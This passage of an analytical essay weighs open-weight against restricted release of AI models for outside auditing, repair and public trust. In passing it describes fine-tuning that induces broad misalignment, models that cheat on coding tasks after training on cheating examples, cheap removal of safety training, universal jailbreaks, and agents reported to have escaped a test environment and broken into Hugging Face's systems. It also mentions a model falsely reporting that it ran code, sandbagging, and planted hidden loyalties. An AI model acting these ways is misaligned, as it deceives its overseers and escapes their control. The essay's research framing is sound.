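General science almost certainly accounts for more of the papers than auditing does, at least up to 2024. Miller and colleagues sorted the papers by what researchers did to a model, not by their purpose, so their counts give no exact share for audits. Of the activities they counted, only examining internals is close to auditing, though fine-tuning can also serve that purpose. Compressing Llama or timing it on a new chip does not test Meta's claims about the model's honesty. GPT-2, a 2019 model that was never meant to be an assistant, accounts for 49 of the papers.

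Some of that science still bears on alignment. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time. The researchers found a weaker effect in an open Qwen model.

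The team made the discovery without access to GPT-4o's weights, which are closed, by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Other researchers then looked for the cause in the internal activity of small open models, because they couldn't see GPT-4o's through the service. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users, who would probably need an open model to repeat even the original experiment.

Fine-tuning studies can also show that open models differ from one another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained gpt-oss and Qwen models on examples of cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards, even without instructions to look for cheats, gpt-oss cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. These results show how the models respond to bad training, but not how they behave as released.

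Contests can produce methods as well as uncover faults. In July 2026, NDIF and a group called Cadenza Labs offered $50,000 for the best ways to detect lies by open models of 27 to 120 billion weights. Thirty teams signed up and 19 eventually submitted entries, three of them in the first week. EleutherAI (2026), which led for most of the month, scored 0.945 with access to the models' internals and 0.926 without it. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would get 0.5. The detector without access had a smaller model check the facts in each answer. EleutherAI expects this to work less well as models become more capable, because a weaker judge may miss a stronger model's errors.

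## Correcting flaws after release, and the alternative of restricted access

The fifth premise of the many-eyes argument is that when outsiders find a fault in an open-weight model, somebody repairs the model and its users switch to the repaired version. Finding the fault improves nothing until both happen. Open-source software projects have a routine for this, but open-weight models mostly don't.

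### From report to repair

In a well-run software project, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the maintainers, often with a proposed fix. A maintainer reads the fix, tests it and merges it into the shared code. The project then publishes a new version, which distributors such as the makers of Ubuntu pass on to users. Users are often slow to install it, as they were after Heartbleed, but outsiders can repair the original code. AISLE's researchers, for example, wrote four of the fixes that OpenSSL published in January 2026.

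Someone who finds a fault in an open-weight model can fine-tune a copy to remove it and offer the result to the developer. But the developer can't review this change the way a maintainer reads a few changed lines of OpenSSL, because fine-tuning may alter billions of weights by tiny amounts. The developer could test the altered model, but would have no good way to rule out that the contributor had added a backdoor along with the repair. This is a reasonable worry after a contributor planted one in xz Utils. So the developer either does its own retraining or leaves the fault in.

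Outsiders can also publish a repaired model under another name, as Perplexity did with R1 1776. DeepSeek's R1 stayed the same, so only people who chose Perplexity's version got the repair.

A developer that retrains a model to fix a flaw is in effect releasing a new model. Removing one behavior can change others, so careful users have to test it again. A company that fine-tuned the old weights also has to repeat that work on the new ones to get the fix. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, and that nothing guarantees they will.

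Closed models are much easier to repair, because the company changes the copies on its own servers and every user gets the new version. When GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could stop distributing but could not recall from people who had downloaded it. But users of a closed model have to accept whatever repair the company makes, and outsiders can't compare the weights before and after to see whether the repair removed the fault or only made it harder to detect.

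People who run an open model can at least fine-tune it or put a filter around it without waiting for the developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes one such filter, Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A filter can stop a plainly harmful answer, but it would be less useful against a model that slants its advice slightly, since each answer might look fine by itself.

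### What happens to Anderson's theorem when repairs fail

Anderson's theorem, that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, assumes that developers fix each bug as soon as someone finds it. His model can also show what happens if they don't.

In the earlier example, defenders test for 10,000 hours, and closing the source makes every bug five times harder to find. Suppose that this testing lowers the open system's failure rate from 100 to 1, in arbitrary units, if defenders fix every bug they find. If they fix only a share f of those bugs, the rest keep causing failures, and the rate after testing is 1 + 99(1 − f).

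The closed system starts with the same bugs but gets only a fifth as much effective testing, so ordinary users run into its faults at a rate of 5 + 95(1 − f). Attackers, who can't read the source, find them at a fifth of that rate.

| Share of discovered bugs fixed | Open system, attackers and users alike | Closed system, attackers | Closed system, ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
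| 90% | 10.9 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 10.5 | 52.5 |
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Incomplete repair favours secrecy when attackers have to search for flaws. If a tenth of the discovered bugs are left in place, attackers do almost four times as well against the open system as against the closed one, because they can use a bug as soon as they find it, while defenders gain nothing from finding a bug that nobody fixes.

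Faults that turn up in ordinary use probably include a good deal of misalignment. For these faults, the open system is never worse if the rate of repair is the same, but its fivefold advantage nearly disappears when half the discovered bugs stay unfixed.

But open and closed models are unlikely to be repaired at the same rate. Suppose the company behind a closed model fixes every fault it finds, so its users encounter faults at a rate of 5. An open model does better only if it receives about 96 percent of the repairs it needs, counting a repair that reaches half the copies in use as half a repair. The exact figure depends on the invented starting rate of 100, and real companies don't fix everything. Even so, a modest shortfall in repair can easily outweigh a large advantage in detection.

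The model also leaves out the fact that publishing a fix shows attackers where the bug was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 could build an attack that read files from the computer of anyone who loaded a certain web page. The attack worked on six recent Firefox releases.

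Firefox users at least receive the fix fairly soon, but old copies of an open-weight model may stay in use as long as somebody finds them convenient. Anyone can also compare those copies with the repaired weights to look for what changed.

### Where to report a flaw

Software projects usually publish a contact for security reports, and the standard public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a number that users of the affected code can look up. Reporting arrangements for AI models are much less settled. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed adapting the software reporting system to AI, with standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send reports to every developer whose model might be affected.

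Much of this was still an aspiration in 2026. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), listed shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as work still to be done. It also called for clear processes inside organisations for reporting incidents and escalating concerns. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese standards committee TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together more closely on rules for disclosing risks.

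For now, a researcher with a finding about an open model can write to the developer, post on the model's discussion page on Hugging Face, or publish a paper. OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss was a more organised channel, but it closed after three weeks.

A researcher who finds a flaw may also not know who should receive the report. If a shopping assistant built on Qwen gives dishonest advice, the cause could be Alibaba's training, the shop's fine-tuning or a prompt added by the company that hosts the model. The researcher may have no way to tell which, and each of the three companies can reasonably suspect the others.

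### The costs of release

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain (2026), lists the controls a developer gives up by releasing them. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, limit how much each customer uses it, investigate abuse, cut people off, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

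Safeguards inside the weights don't make up for the loss, because people can train them away. Toh and Jain cite a study that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, using less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

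Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. In the results that Casper and colleagues review, filtering out whole scientific fields seems to have a lasting effect, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse harmful requests, does not. The second result is a problem for alignment claims, which are about tendencies. Even if auditors confirmed that a released model had good tendencies, someone could cheaply give their own copy different ones.

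The safeguards on closed models also fail. When the testing organisation FAR.AI examined two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. These are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Toh and Jain note that researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But the developer of a closed model can notice these attacks and respond to them.

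Nearly all of these harms come from misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that judgement, but the main objection to open weights does concern what people do with a model that obeys them. The harm they can do depends on the model's capabilities, so the argument became much more pressing in autumn 2026.

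### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on its own. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Four months later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

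Z.AI delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards, and first shared the model with selected partners. Baptista and Chen reported that the company would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Wagner took this as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated, though Concordia AI also works with Z.AI. Once the weights are public, Z.AI probably cannot restrict who uses the functions the model can perform.

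In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that Z.AI released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

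The comparison with Claude fairly describes the two products, but it makes the safeguards seem more important than they are. In its July assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2, CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. Stronger safeguards on GLM-5.3 would have hindered casual misuse, but for a capable attacker the decisive step was publishing the weights.

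Defenders of open models have a good example from July, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that a commercial model refused to help Hugging Face fight the intrusion, so the company used the open GLM-5.2. A closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders because stopping an attack looks a lot like carrying one out. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated.

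The alarm may also have been excessive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites tests of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI institutes. On 41 tasks, the open model never succeeded in running arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes. But these tests were of a different model, and AISI's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show that they quickly became outdated.

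Nathan Lambert, who has argued for open models for years, wrote earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month after Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he says he largely stands by what he wrote, "but I'm nervous about it", and that "fine" understates the trouble ahead for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period.

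Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For instance, Epoch's Firefox exploit works only if the attacker can get people to visit a website. A surge in disclosures does not show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because defenders looking hard for flaws would also cause one, as they did in OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

Many of those involved have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American ones. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. She could be right even if everything Fasano and colleagues say about hacking is true.

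GLM-5.3 supports the many-eyes argument's claim about detecting flaws. A US government agency, a competitor and an independent research group all examined the model within about ten weeks, and at least two of them published findings that were probably unwelcome to Z.AI. Z.AI can give its next model better safeguards, but that doesn't correct GLM-5.3, which anyone who prefers it can keep using unchanged.

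### Access for selected researchers

Outsiders can examine a model's internals without its weights being public. Under restricted researcher access, the developer chooses who can study the model and sets the terms. Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models off public download sites but require access for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

These outsiders get very different levels of access. Some get only early use of the finished model. AISI has tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. A developer could go further and run a service like NDIF on its own servers, so that researchers could read and change a closed model's internal activity without holding the weights. But the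 developer could watch every experiment, and the researchers would have to trust that they were working on the model the public uses.

The developer usually chooses the auditors as well. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, picked the four organisations that tested Inkling and decided which risks each would examine. Toh and Jain discuss who should decide how widely a model is available, and the same options apply to choosing auditors. Developers can act quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and rely on crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, working from published criteria.

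The terms of publication matter as much as access. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. It added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. Readers can't know what METR would have written without the review, even if OpenAI asked for no unreasonable changes. METR had to choose between accepting this condition and learning less about the model.

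| | Public release of weights | Restricted researcher access |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Anyone with the skills and hardware | A few groups, usually chosen by the developer |
| Depth | Full access to the weights, but seldom to the training data | Anything from early chat access to training records and staff |
| Independence | Nobody needs permission to test or publish | The developer can refuse, set terms or end the arrangement |
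| Reproducibility | Others can test the same file years later | Only people with the same access can repeat the work |
| Risk | Misuse that nobody can call back | Leaks and theft, but the developer can withdraw access |

Public release has a smaller advantage in breadth than the table suggests, since few groups can audit a very large model. Restricted access can allow deeper audits, because an auditor with the training records can look for the cause of a fault as well as its symptoms. Restricted access also covers models that no company would publish, including unreleased ones.

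The strongest arguments for public release are independence and reproducibility. If an auditor with restricted access reports that a model is sound, nobody else can check the finding. Even an excellent auditor may hope to be invited back, and that could bias the report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

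The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communicating with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

These public statements don't settle who is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them for good or bad reasons. But outside evaluators learn a lot from a developer's staff, including which tests went badly and what the company decided not to measure. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the company writes the rules on what its staff may tell METR, investigates suspected breaches and decides the punishment. Other employees may now be more careful about what they say to evaluators,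 whether or not OpenAI wants them to be.

Publishing weights would solve only part of this problem. Researchers can study a downloaded Kimi model without depending on Moonshot AI's goodwill, but they can't learn from the weights what worried Moonshot's staff before the release.

### Opening a model in stages

Staged release is meant to combine the two approaches. The developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights only if the earlier steps go well. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November. Thinking Machines Lab proposes stages such as access through a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each step, it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model it holds back might become safe to publish once defences have improved.

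The company acknowledges that defenders learn to protect themselves by working with capable models, but that giving more people access also increases the number who could misuse them. It adds that the stages have to be quick, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

The main advantage of a staged release for the premise about correction is that outsiders can find faults while the developer can still fix every copy, provided the stage lasts long enough. Z.AI's delay for GLM-5.3 was about two weeks, shorter than the gpt-oss contest and far shorter than the roughly four months that academic work on R1's censorship took. A stage long enough for such work would use up most of the time in which an open model is near the frontier, so developers in a race have a strong reason to keep it short.

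Staged release also relies on selected testers when their judgement matters most. Critics can fairly object that this recreates the problem openness was meant to solve, because the public has to trust people the developer chose, on evidence that others can't examine. Others can check the early testers' work only if the developer eventually publishes the weights.

Toh and Jain's independent body would help, because auditors who get their access from a public institution have less reason to please the developer. The public would then have to trust the institution, which may be under political pressure.

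A developer could also promise to publish a closed model's weights once open models had caught up with it, when doing so would add little risk of misuse. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after launching Grok 2. If a company published a checksum of the weights on the day an audit ended, outsiders could later confirm that the released weights were the ones audited and repeat the tests. These later tests would come too late for people who had relied on the model while it was new. But they would give auditors a reason to be careful, because within a year or two outsiders could find a serious fault that the auditors had missed or played down.

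## What a non-expert can conclude from open release

Suppose a parent is deciding whether a child should use a homework helper built on an open-weight model. The parent can't audit the model, but may reason that it is probably fine because the weights have been public for months, plenty of clever people could have examined them, and nobody has reported a problem. The sixth premise of the many-eyes argument, public knowledge, depends largely on how good this reasoning is.

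### The inference from silence

Suppose that a model either has a serious hidden flaw or doesn't. Let a be the chance that somebody carries out a competent audit, d the detection rate, and r the chance that the auditors publish what they find and the parent hears of it. The parent learns of a flaw only if all three things happen, so the chance of hearing about a flaw that exists is a × d × r, and the chance of silence is 1 − adr. If auditors never raise false alarms, there is always silence about a sound model. For someone who began by thinking that the model had a flaw with probability p, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after silence:

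p(1 − adr) / [p(1 − adr) + (1 − p)]

If p = 20 percent, a = 0.5, d = 0.36 and r = 0.8, then 200 of every 1,000 such models have a flaw, and the parent would hear about roughly 29 of those. That leaves 171 flawed models among the 971 the parent hears nothing about, or 17.6 percent. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the probability of a flaw from 20 percent by less than two and a half percentage points.

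| Situation | a | d | r | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some attention, weak methods | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 17.6% |
| Certain attention and publicity, weak methods | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 13.8% |
| Some attention, strong methods | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 13.8% |
| Certain attention and publicity, strong methods | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.4% |

These numbers are illustrative. Only the 0.36 has any experimental basis. It is close to the AuditBench agent's success rate with ordinary chat, in an experiment that used planted flaws.

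A citizen could learn something about a by searching for published audits of the model, although auditors who find nothing often don't publish. They could also roughly estimate r by checking whether the news they read covered earlier findings about similar models. The detection rate is much harder to learn, because even experts don't know it for natural flaws in a large model. No one knows the right starting probability either. Someone who starts at 50 percent ends at 46 percent in the first situation, so silence does very little to settle a disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist.

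False alarms weaken the inference further. If 14.4 percent of sound models drew false reports, the same rate at which flawed models draw correct reports in the first situation, the parent could learn nothing from silence. This worry is realistic because the auditors in AISI's sandbagging game at first flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging.

A published audit that found nothing is better evidence than silence. If the parent knows that a competent audit found no flaw, a and r no longer matter, and the chance of a flaw falls to 13.8 percent with the weak methods or 2.4 percent with the strong ones.

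### "I would have heard about it"

People often assume that something hasn't happened because they haven't heard about it, and they are often right to. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, gives the example of a fan who worries that a team will trade its star player. If there is no news of a trade, it probably hasn't happened yet. But when Goldberg mentioned to a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, the friend confidently denied it, because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall was real, but it had attracted little coverage.

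Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, set out five conditions that Goldberg places on good reasoning from the absence of a report. Some source must cover the subject, its coverage must be reliable, enough time must have passed for a report to appear, there must have been no report, and the reasoner must be in a position to receive a report.

How well open-weight models meet these conditions depends on the fault. If a popular model began insulting its users, the press would cover it within days. But a slight tilt in a model's advice towards one company could go unreported, because no user sees anything worth reporting and it is nobody's job to add up the cases. The parent can therefore infer quite a lot about blatant faults from a lack of reports, but very little about subtle ones. How long the weights have been public also matters, since some of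 OpenSSL's flaws went unreported for more than a decade.

Many people are also badly placed to receive a report. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of 1,690 American adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 31 percent had heard of DeepSeek. News of a fault in a DeepSeek model would mean little to most of the others, even if they were using a product built on it. (The survey offered "Meta AI / Llama" as a single answer, which 67 percent chose, so it doesn't show how many had heard of Meta's open models.)

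Silence is some evidence that an open-weight model has no flaws, though only weak evidence against subtle ones. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which they think Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, misused over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The formula supports them, since silence is evidence whenever a, d and r are all above zero and false alarms are rarer than true reports.

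### A chain with nobody at the end

The parent also assumes that somebody has looked. *Role of Free and Open Source Software in Computer and Internet Security* (2016), which strongly favours open source, warns that everyone might assume that someone has audited a program when no one has.

Software professionals reason in a similar way. One interviewee in *TrustSECO* (2021), a study of why people trust software packages, would trust a package with 300,000 users far more than a new one with five, but admitted the new one might be better. Another thought that with enough users, someone would run into the problems that need fixing. This is sensible for faults that users run into, but it would have badly misled someone about OpenSSL in 2013, when it was widely used and the Heartbleed vulnerability had not yet been reported.

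Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) helps to explain what goes wrong. Hardwig considered an expert, A, who has evidence for some claim, and a layperson, B, who doesn't. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig argued that B's belief is then rational, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry or understand the result. But B's reasons are about A's competence and honesty, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. B may instead rely on C's opinion of A, but any such chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

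With open weights, the chain of trust may not lead to anyone who has examined the model. The parent trusts the school, the school trusts the company that built the homework helper, and the company assumes that researchers have examined the model. If none have, nobody in the chain has any evidence, even though each may have had decent reasons to trust the next. The parent can guard against this by asking who examined the model. "Researchers can inspect the weights" doesn't answer that question, but an answer like "this university group tested the model for political bias in May, and here is its report" does.

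Long chains of trust can work very well when they end in evidence. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. No single person could have done the experiment, and he concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group. Readers must take the paper on trust, but that alone does not make it untrustworthy.

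Hardwig thought that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts rather than work things out alone, because experts are less likely to be mistaken on questions that require sustained inquiry and that such inquiry can effectively answer. Physicists have effective methods for measuring how long a particle lives, but auditors' methods for finding a hidden loyalty in an AI model are much less effective. A layperson who defers to auditors on whether a model has one should therefore mostly end up sharing their uncertainty.

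### Choosing between experts

Suppose the developer's contractor reports finding no political bias in the model behind the homework helper, but a university group reports that the model favours one government. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably prefer one expert to another without becoming an expert. He thought Hardwig had given too little weight to the evidence that novices can collect, such as how well each expert argues, what other experts think, who has an interest in the answer and who has been right before.

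The parent can't judge an argument about patterns in a model's internal activity, but might notice that the university group answers each of the contractor's objections while the contractor ignores the group's objections. Goldman considered this a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though an unreliable one, because a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are.

Counting the experts on each side is riskier. Let H be the claim that the model is sound. If an expert X endorses H, the parent should multiply the odds in favour of H by

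P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false).

If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the parent should multiply again, by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

If Y just repeats whatever X says, both of these last probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman pointed out that the same is true when Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, if Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

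For example, suppose the parent starts with odds of four to one that the model is sound, and each auditor is twice as likely to pass a sound model as a flawed one. One clean audit raises the odds to eight to one, which leaves an 11 percent chance of a flaw. A hundred articles reporting that audit leave the chance at 11 percent. A second clean audit whose mistakes are independent of the first's would reduce it to about 6 percent. If both teams run the same AI agent with the same tools, the chance falls somewhere in between, probably closer to 11 percent.

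In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle that an opinion adds nothing if it depends on another expert's, and argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement seems informative in at least one situation. If the follower can tell good auditors from bad ones, the parent can learn something about an auditor from the follower's choice to trust them. An experienced safety researcher who shares an audit therefore adds a little evidence even without repeating the work, unlike someone who shares every alarming headline.

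A novice can find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But if developer-funded audits of AI models were unfavourable only 5 percent of the time, a favourable one would mean little. Even if every unfavourable audit were correct, a favourable one could lower a 20 percent chance of a flaw only to about 16 percent.

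Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Novices can sometimes check these records without being experts themselves, because some claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for everybody to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there that day will only have to look up. If an astronomer keeps predicting eclipses correctly, even novices can tell that the astronomer is an expert.

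The parent can check a report of a fault in the same way. If the university group publishes its questions, the parent can put them to the model and see whether the answers tilt as the group says. If a group's published examples keep working, the parent has some reason to trust its more technical claims. A clean audit can't be checked this way, because it will never become obvious to everyone that a model has no hidden loyalty. Auditors can build a track record only indirectly, through blind games in which the organisers plant flaws in a model and reveal them at the end.

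### What changes for the layperson when weights are public

Hardwig accepted that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Published weights make refusing more useful because they give people more choice about whom to rely on instead. A consumer group, a newspaper or a parliament can hire its own auditor without asking the developer.

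Other people can also re-run the tests. Hardwig noted that bias matters less among fellow experts than between an expert and a layperson, because experts can test one another's arguments and detect the bias. A parent who can't detect a biased audit might still be protected by a rival group that can, but only if that group bothers to check. Hardwig also observed that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and seems suspicious. A reassuring audit of a model that will soon be out of date may seem neither to anyone. Few groups can audit the largest models, which makes a repeat even less likely.

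In principle, the parent could learn to audit models. Hardwig thought a talented person could escape dependence on any particular expert, but someone who tried to do without experts altogether would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A newly trained auditor would still rely on other people's tools, on published work about what those tools measure, and probably on an AI agent that somebody else trained.

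Having a model's weights is far from understanding them. *Transparent to whom* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) makes this point in its subtitle, "no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". Nobody can read weights directly, so the public always gets someone's interpretation of an experiment. Non-experts therefore rely on testimony whether the weights are open or closed. Open weights can make that testimony more independent and easier to challenge, if someone competent gives it.

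### Would a developer dare to lie?

Defenders of open weights can make a better argument than silence by saying that a developer who publishes the weights has a strong reason not to make false claims, because the developer knows that anyone might examine the weights, now or later. On this view, the parent can trust the developer somewhat more even if nobody ever audits the weights. In the formula, deterrence lowers p, the probability of a flaw before the parent considers the silence.

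Deterrence can work even when audits usually fail. Suppose a developer gains G from lying about its model and loses L if the lie is exposed. If the chance of exposure is q, lying is worthwhile only when G is greater than q × L. With the weak figures used earlier, q is 0.144, so L has to be about seven times G to deter lying. With the strong figures, L has to be only slightly more than G. A company that depends on the trust of businesses and governments might well lose seven times what it gained from one false claim about honesty.

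The chance of exposure also grows with time, because nobody can withdraw published weights and the tools for examining them keep improving. A 14.4 percent chance of exposure each year would mean a 54 percent chance over five years. A developer planning to lie therefore has to consider the methods that may exist in 2031 as well as today's.

But hardly anyone would still be using the model in 2031, so exposure then might do the developer little harm. The developer may also know how few people are looking, in which case the possibility of an audit won't deter it much. A developer that plants a loyalty can test it against the published auditing tools before release, which further lowers the chance of exposure. Even if someone finds the loyalty, the developer can blame its training data, and outsiders who have only the weights will usually struggle to prove otherwise.

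Deterrence also applies only to claims that the developer knows to be false. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model sometimes produces false reports of having run code, and there is no sign that anyone at Alibaba wanted this. The prospect of an embarrassing discovery might still push a company that sincerely believes its model is honest to test more carefully before release, or to make claims too vague for any audit to refute.

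### Publishing as a sign of confidence

A related defence treats the decision to publish as evidence in itself. In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) ask readers which locksmith they would trust most. One publishes the workings of his locks so that everyone, including thieves, can judge them. He would seem to be confident in his work, since a locksmith with something to hide would prefer to keep his designs secret.

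Whether the same is true of AI developers depends on how often those with something to hide release their weights anyway. Suppose developers release the weights of 80 percent of sound models but only 50 percent of flawed ones. Learning that a model's weights are public then lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 13.5 percent, a larger drop than silence produced with the weak figures. If developers release sound and flawed models equally often, learning that the weights are public doesn't lower the chance.

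A developer can hold back a model because of a flaw only if it knows about the flaw. Suppose developers know about the flaws in a quarter of flawed models, publish half of those, and publish the other flawed models at the same 80 percent rate as sound ones. The chance that a published model is flawed is then 18.5 percent, so most of the reassurance is gone. These rates are as invented as the earlier ones, but whatever the exact numbers, the more often developers are unaware of flaws in their own models, the less reassurance their confidence provides.

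A signal also has to be hard to fake, and publishing weights is easy. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the number of models on Hugging Face has grown to over two million, and "public availability does not necessarily imply meaningful openness". Many developers publish to win users, and they have that reason whether their model is flawed or sound. Releasing only the weights is also like giving away a lock without the drawings that another locksmith could read.

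Keeping weights private is weak evidence of guilt for similar reasons, because a company may be protecting its income or trying to prevent misuse.

A developer could make a more convincing commitment by offering a large prize to anyone who shows that its model has a hidden loyalty, and letting an outside body judge the entries. A developer that knew of such a loyalty would expect to lose the money. If it didn't know, the prize would at least attract people to look for one. OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss was a step towards this, although some of the judges were its own staff.

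### Does openness make people trust AI more?

Supporters of openness often say that it builds public trust in AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes openness as a way to build trust because it allows independent scrutiny and "public validation" of AI producers' claims. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) says that open source improves public trust through transparency. It cites a finding that 61 percent of people are ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it, which shows that trust is low but not that publishing models would raise it. It also concedes that the technical nature of AI research creates substantial barriers for typical citizens.

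In polling by the American organisation Fathom (2025), more than 75 percent of respondents supported guardrails on AI in a list of areas that included transparency. But people who want transparency because they distrust AI companies may still distrust those companies after getting it.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people in the United Arab Emirates trusted AI more when they found it explainable, and that the effect of official transparency policies in the Nordic countries depended on the context. It also links trust in AI to familiarity with it and to a general tendency to trust other people. These findings are little evidence about open release, because publishing a file of weights is very different from explaining a decision.

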